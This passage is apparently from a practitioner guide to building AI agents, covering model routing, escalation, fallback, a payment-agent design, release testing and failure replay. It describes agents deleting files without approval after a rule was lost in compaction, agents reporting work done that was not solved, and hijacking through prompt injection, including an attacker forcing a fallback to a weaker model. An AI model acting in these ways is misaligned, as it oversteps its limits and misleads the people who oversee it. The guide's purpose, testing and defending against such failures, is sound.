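In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that most of an agent's model calls don't need a large model. They define a small model as one that can run on ordinary consumer hardware, which in 2025 usually meant fewer than 10 billion parameters. Agents mostly make narrow, repetitive calls, such as extracting a date or filling in a tool call, and a small model trained for these can do them well at a much lower cost. The researchers would keep large models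 for open-ended reasoning and conversation. They estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls in three open-source agents.

The paper also discusses objections to using small models. Large models have a broader understanding of language, which should help with unusual cases. Providers that serve many customers can also run large models efficiently, which reduces the price advantage of small ones.

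Results on narrow tasks support using small models. In an older experiment, OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini on 1,000 labelled news articles. The trained model matched the 91.5% accuracy that GPT-4o reached with five examples in its prompt, at less than 2% of the cost.

One of Lehrburger's tests supports both sides. Five Haiku subagents each gathered one kind of fact about a claim, and Sonnet made the decision from a short list of rules instead of the full manual. This setup cost 1.9 cents per claim, about the same as Haiku alone, and got nine of ten claims right in both runs. Both times, Sonnet wrongly denied the remaining claim on the grounds that the driver was unauthorised. The subagents had correctly reported that he was the policyholder's son and lived at home, but the short list left out the exception in the manual that covered him.

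Anthropic's argument that stronger models take fewer turns didn't hold for these claims. Haiku made slightly fewer requests than Opus, so it was cheaper per claim, but it was wrong too often. A small model is therefore best used for steps with a clear output that a program can check, and is poorly suited to judging whether a rule has an exception.

### Routing

Routing means choosing a model before the work starts. The simplest form is a fixed rule. For example, OpenAI's *Building agents* suggests having GPT-5.6 Terra talk with the user and pass demanding tasks to GPT-6 Astra.

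A trained router estimates which model is worth its price. *SWE-Router* (2026), which is about coding agents, describes the usual calculation for a small and a large model:

1. Estimate the probability that each model will complete the task, r_small and r_large.
2. Multiply each model's expected cost, c_small or c_large, by a weight λ that converts dollars into probability.
3. Use the small model if r_small − λ × c_small > r_large − λ × c_large. Otherwise, use the large one.

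Suppose the small model succeeds 80% of the time for $0.05 and the large one 97% of the time for $0.50. The large model raises the success rate by 17 percentage points for an extra $0.45, so the router should choose it whenever a completed task is worth more than $0.45 ÷ 0.17, or about $2.65.

FrugalGPT (2023) and RouteLLM (2024) popularised choosing among models for single questions. Choosing a model for an agent is harder, because the description of a task often doesn't show how difficult it is. A one-line bug report may lead to a one-line fix or a search through fifty files. SWE-Router therefore bases its choice on the first few turns of the agent's work as well as the description.

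Asking a language model to choose which model should handle a task works badly. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) tested eight models in this role, and all of them chose worse than a reference method. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight at coding, was the worst at choosing models.

#### Savings and hidden costs

Some routers choose a model separately for each step. *AgentRouter* (2026) uses a small classifier to assign each step to one of four model tiers. In its opening example, a seven-step task costs $0.42 when a large model does every step and $0.18 when a small model does four of them for $0.03 each. The saving is that large only if those four steps were unusually expensive with the large model. If all seven had cost the same with the large model, the total would have fallen only to $0.30.

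AgentRouter reports saving 71.8% across its tests while keeping 97.3% of the best model's quality. *TurnCost* (2026) objects that this calculation counts only output tokens and ignores caching. An agent's history is mostly input, and as Martin explains, a cache works only for the model that created it. A new model therefore has to process the whole history again.

At the prices in Lehrburger's tutorial, reading cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price, and writing text to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal price. If an agent has a history of 100,000 tokens and its next step produces 1,000 tokens of output, that step costs 7.5 cents if the agent stays with Opus 5. It costs 26 cents if the agent switches to Sonnet 5, even though Sonnet's listed price is less than half as high, because the history has to be written to Sonnet's cache. Later steps with Sonnet cost about 3 cents each,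 so switching saves money only if Sonnet does at least six steps in a row.

Routing can still be worthwhile when caching is taken into account. *Switchcraft* (2026), which presents a router for tool calls, included caching in its costs and found that choosing a model at every turn was better than two alternatives that switched less. Keeping the current model while it seemed adequate cost 7.3% more. Routing only the first turn cost 19% less but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. In a test that ran the tool calls, the router got 72.7% of turns right, while GPT-5.4 got 77.3% right at 3.8 times the cost. Whether the router's savings are worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra errors would do.

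### Escalation

Escalation lets the cheap model try before the harness decides whether to pay for a stronger one:

1. The small model does the task or prepares a draft.
2. A program, a test or another model checks the result.
3. If the result passes, the harness accepts it.
4. If it fails, the harness gives the task to the large model, preferably from a clean starting point.
5. If the large model's result also fails a check, a person takes over.

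The calculation below leaves out the last step. The small model costs $0.05 and succeeds 80% of the time. The check costs $0.01, catches 90% of failures and wrongly rejects 5% of successes. The large model costs $0.50 and succeeds 97% of the time. These figures are illustrative. Out of 100 tasks, the check divides the small model's results like this:

| Small model's result | Check accepts | Check rejects |
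|---|---|---|
| 80 correct | 76 | 4 |
| 20 wrong | 2 | 18 |

The harness escalates the 22 rejected tasks. In general, if the small model's success rate is p, the check catches a share d of failures and wrongly rejects a share f of successes, and the large model succeeds on a share q of the escalated tasks:

escalation rate = p × f + (1 − p) × d

average cost = small model + check + escalation rate × large model

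error rate = (1 − p) × (1 − d) + escalation rate × (1 − q)

The average cost is $0.05 + $0.01 + 0.22 × $0.50 = $0.17, about a third of the cost of using the large model for everything. The error rate is 2% + 22% × 3%, or about 2.7%, slightly lower than the large model's 3%.

But the tasks that reach the large model are harder than average. If it succeeds on only 85% of them, the error rate rises to 2% + 22% × 15% = 5.3%. Task difficulty alone could lower its success rate only to 86%, because a model that fails on 3 of 100 tasks would still complete 19 of the 22 escalated tasks even if all three failures fell among them. The success rate can drop further if the large model has to continue from the small model's mistakes instead of starting again.

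Escalation has an error rate of 5.3%, but it is still cheaper than using the large model alone if errors do little harm. The large model becomes the better choice once an average error costs more than about $13, based on the formula for cost per acceptable result.

The quality of the check matters at least as much as the price of the models. If the check caught only half of the failures, the harness would escalate 14 tasks instead of 22. The average cost would fall to $0.13, which would look like an improvement to a developer who tracked only cost, but the error rate would be over 10%.

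Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested escalation on five sets of questions with eight models. Using two models improved accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over the best single model with the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no further improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. One reason is that when a model has low confidence, the question is often hard for every model, so the stronger model gets it wrong too. The tests used single questions rather than agent tasks, but the same problem would affect an agent.

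#### Letting the small model ask for help

A developer can let the small model decide when it needs help instead of running a separate check. With Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the small model calls the advisor like any other tool, and Anthropic's server sends the full history to a stronger model. The stronger model has no tools and returns only advice. The small model then continues.

On SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor came within 10% of Fable's score at 63% of the price. The same method did badly on the insurance claims. Haiku with Opus as its advisor got 80% of the claims right at an average cost of 11 cents, while Sonnet alone at medium effort got all of them right for 5 cents. Lehrburger found that Haiku got the claims right when it consulted Opus, and that its errors were borderline cases it decided without consulting Opus.

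A model that lacks the judgement to decide a case may also fail to identify it as difficult. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) points out that a model can be confident and wrong. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models differ widely in how readily they escalate a decision, and that size doesn't predict this. The escalation thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points.

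Lehrburger instead recommends escalating on a simple external signal, such as a payment above a certain amount or a high fraud score. The harness can apply such a rule without relying on the small model's judgement. A developer with a good estimate of the risk can use costs to set the threshold. If the large model costs $0.50 and an error costs $20, escalation is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of an error by more than 2.5 percentage points.

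#### Why the check has to come before an irreversible action

The calculation assumes that the harness can discard a rejected result. If each task is a payment and the small model sends the money before the check, 20 of the 100 payments are wrong, and the check flags 18 of them only after the money has gone. Escalation can then make things worse, because the large model receives the 22 rejected tasks and makes those payments again, including the four that were correct the first time.

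The small model should therefore only propose the payment. The harness checks the proposal, escalates it if necessary, and pays once. This brings wrong payments back down to 3 to 5 per 100, still far too many for most companies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that agents pause for a person's confirmation before irreversible actions in high-stakes work. In this example, the person would see one final proposal per task, after the automatic check had removed most of the errors.

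### Switching models partway through a task

An agent's next action affects everything it sees afterwards, so a model that takes over partway through a task doesn't just continue the old one's plan. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) interrupted coding agents 30% or 70% of the way through a task, rebuilt their working environment, and let either the same model or a different one continue. Switching models changed 61% to 94% of the remaining actions. After an early switch, about three quarters of the runs differed from the original at the next action, compared with 6% to 35% when the same model continued.

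This casts doubt on savings that researchers calculate from recorded runs, because these calculations assume that the rest of the run would have stayed the same. In Gonuguntla's tests, a method of this kind never correctly predicted a success. In five cases, it either predicted a success that didn't happen or missed one that did. The models were small and solved at most 3% of the tasks, so the study is much better evidence about changes in behaviour than about success. It suggests, but can't confirm, that an agent should move to a stronger model early and to a weaker one late.

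Escalation to a larger model can be temporary or permanent. In *AgentCollab* (2026), the small model reports after each step whether it is making progress. If it isn't, a large model takes over for a limited number of steps and then hands the task back. *TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) makes the handover permanent, which avoids repeated switching. Its success rate was 7.4 to 11.1 percentage points higher than that of other kinds of routing at a similar cost, but this result comes only from a simulation.

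The developer also has to make sure that the new model can use the existing history. An agent with 400,000 tokens of history can't move to a model with a 200,000-token window until the harness compacts the history, and compaction may remove a standing instruction. Martin suggests changing models at a compaction, since the cache is lost then anyway. That saves money, but the new model depends entirely on the summary, and a small model may not write a good enough one.

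A limit like this can go unnoticed with the advisor tool. If the history is too long for the advisor's window, or the advisor is overloaded, the small model receives an error and continues without advice, but the request doesn't fail. A developer who requires a stronger model's review before a risky step therefore needs the harness to confirm that the review happened.

Some of the state may be missing from the history. Another company's model can't use encrypted items, such as those in Codex's compacted history. An action may also be under way during the switch. If the old model requested a payment and the harness hadn't yet recorded the result, the new model may request it again. A log of completed actions outside the model's context, and a payment system that accepts each invoice number only once, prevent this.

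#### Automatic fallback

A harness may switch to a backup model when the main one is overloaded or unavailable. This keeps a chatbot running, but it can remove an agent's protection against hijacking without anyone noticing. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna was far easier to hijack than Claude Opus 5. If a developer chose Opus for its resistance and listed Luna as the backup, the agent's security would depend on Anthropic's servers being available. An attacker might also be able to cause the switch, for example by sending a document too long for the main model.

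Every backup model should therefore pass the same elimination tests as the main one, with the same tools. If none does, the harness can stop and wait, or continue with read-only tools. It should also record which model produced each action. Otherwise someone investigating an error may examine the wrong model.

### A complete choice for an invoice agent

Suppose a company receives 300 supplier invoices a month by email, averaging $2,000 each. It wants an agent to compare each invoice with the purchase order and delivery record, investigate any differences, and pay. All figures in this example are illustrative.

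At 5,000 tokens each, the invoices come to 1.5 million tokens, more than any current model can hold. The harness therefore starts a new context for each invoice, which also keeps the number of dependent steps small. Security is the hardest test to pass, because the agent reads mail from strangers, has access to company records and can move money.

| Step | Who does it | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
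| Extract the supplier, invoice number, amount and bank account | Claude Opus 5.5 and, separately, Claude Haiku 5.5 | No tools |
| Compare the two extractions, then match them with the order, delivery and earlier payments | A program | Read-only access to records |
| Investigate invoices that don't match | Claude Opus 5.5 | Read-only access to that supplier's records; may propose a payment or draft a question |
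| Prepare each payment | A program, using the bank account in the company's own supplier list | May create a draft |
| Approve payments | A person, who sees the payee, account, amount and reason | May approve or reject |
| Send payments | A program | May send approved drafts, once per invoice |

It makes sense to use Opus to read the invoices, because using Haiku alone would save less than $9 a month and a single wrong payment costs $2,000. With 500 tokens of output per invoice, Opus costs $9 a month and Haiku about 23 cents. Haiku is worth adding as a second reader, because it costs almost nothing and a person can check the invoices on which the two models disagree. Both models may still misread the same blurred scan, so agreement doesn't prove that a reading is correct. At 300,000 invoices a month, the difference in cost would be almost $9,000, and it would make sense to test Haiku as the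 first reader, with Opus for the invoices that fail a check.

If 60 invoices need investigation and each uses 200,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens over several calls, Opus costs another $54. The company has to test Opus 5.5 with hostile invoices before settling on it, because the injection results described earlier cover Opus 5, not Opus 5.5. There is no backup model, so if Opus is unavailable, the invoices wait until the next day.

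A person should always decide when the supplier is new, the bank details have changed, the amount is above a set limit, or the two readings disagree. For changed bank details, the person should call the supplier on a number the company already has, not one from the invoice. The harness should enforce the limit on amounts. The manual for Lehrburger's insurance agent set its spending limits, and the weaker models often mishandled cases that belonged with a supervisor or the fraud unit.

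The company may want to drop the approval step for the remaining invoices. If approval takes two minutes and the approver's time costs $40 an hour, the step costs $1.33 per invoice, or $400 a month. Suppose a wrong payment loses the full $2,000 and the approver would have caught it. Dropping approval saves money only if fewer than 1 payment in 1,500 is wrong. To be 95% confident of that, the company would need to see about 4,500 payments in a row without an error, which would take 15 months. Even then, it would know little about how the model would handle a determined attacker. No model's published results include evidence of that kind, so no model should release these payments without approval.

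For a $100 invoice, though, approval is worth its cost only if more than about 1 payment in 75 would otherwise be wrong. The company could let the program pay small invoices automatically, up to a fixed monthly total, when the order, delivery and stored bank account all match. A hijacked model could then cost the company no more than that total each month.

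## How to test the choice and find the cause of a failure

The company in the last example chose the invoice agent's models largely from estimates. Before release, it has to run the whole agent on realistic work, with its real harness, tools and approval steps, and try to make it fail. If the agent later makes an error, a developer can restore it to its state just before the error and change one thing at a time to find the cause.

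### Tests before release

In May 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published advice on using OpenClaw safely. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) is practical guidance based on the experience of other agencies and of companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent, not on an experiment. It recommends that developers decide before testing what evidence will count as a pass or a fail. It also recommends that they attempt actions the agent's limits should prevent, because other settings on the machine can stop a restriction from working.

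The case study treats human approval as something to test separately. Developers should check that the agent asks for approval in different situations, including long multi-step processes, and that it behaves properly when the user refuses. For example, an agent asked to "clean up the folder" should show a preview and wait for approval before it deletes anything. IMDA gives no minimum length for these processes, but they should be long enough to trigger compaction, because the agent may then lose the rule that it must ask for approval.

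For the shared-folder agent, this advice and the earlier findings suggest four tests:

1. Use as much data as the largest real job. If some users have 3,000 documents, test on a copy of a folder that size, including the longest files.

2. Keep the agent running until the harness has compacted the history as often as it would in the largest job, and confirm this in the log. A lower compaction threshold makes the test cheaper, but summaries of short histories tend to keep more rules, so some runs have to use the real threshold.

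3. After compaction, request something that one of the user's rules forbids. The rule should be about conduct, since *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that summaries drop such rules far more often than descriptions of the task. Include some requests that the rules allow, so that an agent that refuses everything doesn't pass.

4. Refuse the agent's request for approval. In other runs, approve only some of the files or don't answer at all. The agent fails if it deletes anything without approval or gets the same result another way, for instance by overwriting the files.

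A program should judge the result by checking the folder, because the agent's final message may be wrong. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) cites an analysis of 1,750 runs in which one model submitted work every time but solved the task only 44% of the time. She suggests starting with five to ten tasks from real past work, each with a starting state the developer can rebuild and an outcome a program can check.

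### What repeated runs show

One successful run shows that the agent can do the task, but not how often it will. Researchers use two measures for repeated runs. The first, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k tries, and the second, pass^k, is the chance that every try succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

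| Success rate per run | At least one success in 5 | 5 successes in 5 | 20 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99.8% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 95% | 82% |

Jarmak recommends choosing the measure that matches how people will use the agent. If a programmer can pick the best of five proposed changes, pass@5 is reasonable. An agent that deletes files unsupervised needs a high pass^k, because nobody can discard its bad attempts.

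An average success rate doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs on ten tasks. It may always complete eight of the tasks and never the other two, in which case the developer can give those two to a person. Or it may succeed 80% of the time on every task, in which case the developer can't predict which runs will fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases with a consistency score of (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate on that task, averaged over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate.

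They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. One involves research and file handling, and the other simulates customer service. Consistency was low for all the models, even with deliberate randomness switched off where possible. Overall reliability, which also covered robustness and how well the models judged their own chances of success, improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

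Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, so a developer should test several phrasings of the same request. Most models handled tool failures well. The study used only one harness per benchmark, so its scores may not apply to another agent, but its method is easy to copy.

When a test produces no failures, a simple rule gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. If the true rate is f, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the limit at 95% confidence:

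highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 30 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. After 300 such runs, the limit falls to about 1%, but if one of the 300 fails, it is about 1.6%.

The rule applies only to runs that resemble the agent's real work and are independent of one another. Running one easy task 300 times provides little evidence about other tasks. Ten runs that continue from the same summary are not independent, because they all lack whatever the summary left out. A developer testing compaction should have the harness write a new summary for each run.

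The checker can also be wrong. If it wrongly fails 1% of good runs and the developer requires 50 tasks to pass five times each, a perfect agent has a 92% chance of at least one false failure. Jarmak advises deciding before the test starts how many failures will block a release. Otherwise, people may be tempted to explain away a failure in a version they all want to ship.

### What to check first after a wrong action

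After a wrong action, the developer should stop the agent, revoke its access and save the logs before restarting anything. IMDA warns that OpenClaw writes its logs by default to a temporary directory that the computer clears on restart. The developer should then answer three questions before running any experiment.

1. Which model actually ran? Nous Research's *Troubleshooting*, a checklist for users who think their Hermes Agent has got worse, starts here and puts its steps in order of how often each turns out to be the answer. In Hermes, a change of model on the dashboard affects only new sessions, so an open chat keeps running the old one. The harness may also have switched to a backup, or used a different model for a subagent or a summary.

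2. Did the harness cut or summarise the text beforehand? The log should show each compaction. The developer should also check what window size the harness assumes. Nous Research notes that Ollama, a program for running local models, reports the largest window a model supports, even if the user has configured a smaller one. A harness that relies on this figure may send more text than the model can take in.

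3. Was the instruction in the text the model received? The developer needs the exact prompt for the call that produced the action, not the chat on the user's screen. A saved "memory" may be missing too. Hermes loads its memory into the system prompt only at the start of a session, so a rule saved during a session doesn't appear there until the next one.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which describes a way to improve how harnesses manage context, sorts information failures into four kinds: missing, degraded, buried and polluted. In the shared-folder example, the rule about confirmation might be missing, degraded by a summary to "be careful when deleting", or intact but buried in 100,000 tokens of documents. The prompt might also be polluted by an outdated list of files that misleads the model.

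These checks often suggest a cause, but they can't confirm it. Even if the rule was missing when the agent deleted the files, the agent might have deleted them with the rule in place.

### How to replay a failure

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished run can't separate what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it. This applies to much of the published research on agent failures, including the HORIZON study, which used a language model to sort failed runs into categories. Models are also poor at this kind of reading. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reports that the best accuracy was about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark for identifying which step caused a failure.

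Replaying the run gives better evidence. The developer restores the situation just before the error, changes one thing and lets the agent continue:

1. Restore the files, the prompt and any running programs to their state just before the model call that produced the wrong action. Use a copy of the folder and simulated versions of tools that send or pay, so the replays can't do any harm. If an earlier error had already damaged the folder, start before that error.

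2. Replay the run unchanged, several times. This shows how often the error recurs without any correction.

3. Change one thing, such as restoring the missing instruction, and replay the run the same number of times.

4. Have a program count the wrong actions in each condition.

The unchanged replays are necessary because an agent may do better on a second attempt by luck. Shah notes that hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at settings meant to remove randomness. A single successful replay after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the correction worked.

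*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this comparison to test how well 13 models could repair other agents' failures. The researchers collected 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop, where agents handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock. Each model read a failed run and replaced one action, and the original agent then continued five times from that point. The score was the resulting success rate minus the success rate when the agent repeated its original action. The best model scored 51.3 percentage points, and all 13 models failed to repair the same five runs. When the researchers made a strong model intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, so it is often too late to repair a run at the step where the damage appears.

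A replay can differ from the original run if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always behaved like one another, but in 9 of the 24 cases they behaved differently from the original run. When tools failed more often, the copies differed from the original in 20 cases. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, and including it removed all the differences. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the final scores never changed, so the effect on a real agent is unknown. A developer should still compare the restored run with the original as well as with other copies.

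### An illustrative diagnosis

Suppose the shared-folder agent deletes 40 drafts without approval. The developer checks the log and finds that the intended model was running, that the harness had compacted the history twice, and that the latest summary left out the rule about confirmation. The developer then restores the state from just before the deletion and runs 20 replays in each condition. These results are invented for illustration.

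| Condition | Replays with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 14 of 20 |
| Instruction restored in the user's exact words | 5 of 20 |
| History shortened, instruction still missing | 13 of 20 |
| Summary replaced with a complete one | 4 of 20 |
| Stronger model, instruction still missing | 9 of 20 |
| Instruction restored and history shortened | 5 of 20 |
| Instruction restored and stronger model | 0 of 20 |
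| Deletion tool blocked without approval | 0 of 20, with 14 blocked attempts |

Restoring the instruction cut the deletions from 14 to 5. If the instruction had no effect, a difference this large would occur only about 1% of the time. Its absence was therefore a major cause of the deletions. The complete summary helped about as much, probably because it included the instruction.

But the agent still deleted files in five replays with the rule in its prompt, so there is a second cause. Shortening the history didn't help, so length is an unlikely explanation. The stronger model with the rule deleted nothing, which suggests the original model didn't follow the rule reliably. The evidence for this is weaker, since a difference between 5 and 0 could just about be due to chance. Another 50 replays of both conditions would be worthwhile. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their inbox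 test, where restating the instruction prevented many but not all of the deletions.

The stronger model's result without the rule, 9 compared with 14, could easily be chance. A change that prevents an error doesn't always show what caused it, so even a clear improvement wouldn't prove that the first model lacked skill. The stronger model may simply be more cautious about deleting things.

The block works, but the agent still tried to use the tool 14 times, so its behaviour hasn't changed. The developer should pin the rule, keep the block and test the stronger model further. Twenty replays without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 15%, which is far too high to rely on the rule and the stronger model without the block.

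Other results would have pointed elsewhere:

| Pattern in the replays | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The error hardly ever recurs when nothing is changed | It is rare, or the replay doesn't match the original run. Check the restored state and run more replays. |
| Restoring the instruction stops the error | The missing instruction was necessary for the error. |
| The instruction was present, and shortening the history stops the error | The model had the text but used it poorly. |
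| A new summary stops the error, but restoring the instruction doesn't | The old summary misstated the task or left out something else. |
| Only a stronger model stops the error, with all the necessary text present | The task is too hard for the original model. |
| Either of two changes stops the error | Two faults caused it together, and fixing one leaves the other in place. |
| Two changes stop the error only in combination | There are two faults, and either can cause the error alone. |
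| Only removing the permission stops the error | The cause is still unknown. Look for a planted instruction or an unclear request. |

If either of two changes would fix a failure, a developer who stops after the first one works will miss the second fault. Shah divides responsibility among steps by holding different combinations of them fixed and rerunning the rest. In an artificial example built so that two steps caused the failure only together, the method gave them nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. It has so far worked only on artificial examples of this kind. For most purposes, testing the two most promising changes separately and together is enough.

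### Common symptoms

The table gives a starting point for failures that don't justify a full set of replays.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows a rule on small jobs and breaks it on large ones | Compaction removed the rule | Read the summary, then restore the rule and replay | Pin the rule or put it in the system prompt; enforce approval in software |
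| It overlooks a fact that is in a long prompt | The prompt exceeds its usable context | Ask the same question with a short prompt | Use smaller batches or clear old results |
| All its work suddenly gets worse | A different model is running | Check the model name recorded for each call | Restore the intended model and restrict backups |
| Compaction happens much too early | The harness assumes the wrong window size | Compare its figure with the model server's setting | Set the size by hand |
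| It repeats finished work | The summary failed or omitted the progress so far | Check the summary's length and content | Keep a progress file; change the model that summarises |
| It breaks a rule that is clearly in a short prompt | The model misread the rule or knowingly exceeded it | Read its reasoning, then replay with another model | Change the model and block the action in software |
| The same task sometimes works and sometimes fails | One step is unreliable | Run it 20 times and find where the failures begin | Add a check at that step or use a stronger model |
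| It does something unrelated after reading outside text | Prompt injection | Remove the suspicious passage and replay | Restrict its tools and use a more resistant model |
| It makes the same payment twice | The harness lost the first result and tried again | Compare the harness's log with the bank's record | Have the payment system accept each invoice only once |

### What to log

A developer can replay a failure only if the harness saved enough information. For each model call, the harness should record the exact prompt, the model's name and version, its settings and its full reply. For each compaction, it should keep the earlier history, the summary and the name of the model that wrote the summary. If the provider encrypts the summary, the developer can't read it and has to test the agent's behaviour instead.

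The log should also record the versions of the harness, system prompt and tool descriptions, and every approval, refusal and switch to a backup model. Before an irreversible action, the harness should save a copy of whatever the action will change. A backup of the shared folder would let the developer replay the deletion and restore the files for the user.

Each tool call needs two entries, one when the harness sends the request and one when it saves the result. In an example from Jarmak, a service creates a support ticket, but the agent's program crashes before it saves the result. Separate entries make it clear that the request was sent but no result was saved, so someone can check with the service before the agent tries again.

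The agent must not be able to change or switch off its own log. IMDA recommends running the log and the emergency stop in a separate system that the agent can't reach. The log will contain the same private documents and messages as the prompts, so it also needs access limits and a deletion date.

### When to test again

Jarmak recommends repeating the full set of tests whenever the model, harness, prompt, tools, sandbox or checking program changes. Each kind of change has its own risks:

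- A new model version may write different summaries or use tools more boldly, even if its benchmark scores are higher.
- A harness update may change the compaction prompt or threshold without any visible effect on short tasks.
- A changed tool may return longer results, which fill the window sooner, or offer a new way to do something forbidden.
- A larger workload may cause the first compaction, as in the inbox example.

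The developer should keep the old version working and run it on some of the same tasks as the new one. If the old version now fails tests it used to pass, something outside the agent has changed, such as a website or the checking program, and comparing the new version's scores with the old version's earlier scores would be misleading. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend testing at intervals even when the developer has changed nothing, because the services and data an agent relies on can change without notice.

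Every serious failure should become a new test case. After fixing it, the developer has to rerun the whole test set, because the earlier passes came from the old version. In the shared-folder example, the set would now include a case with a full-size folder, two compactions and a request to free up space. The agent would pass only if all 40 drafts were still there at the end.
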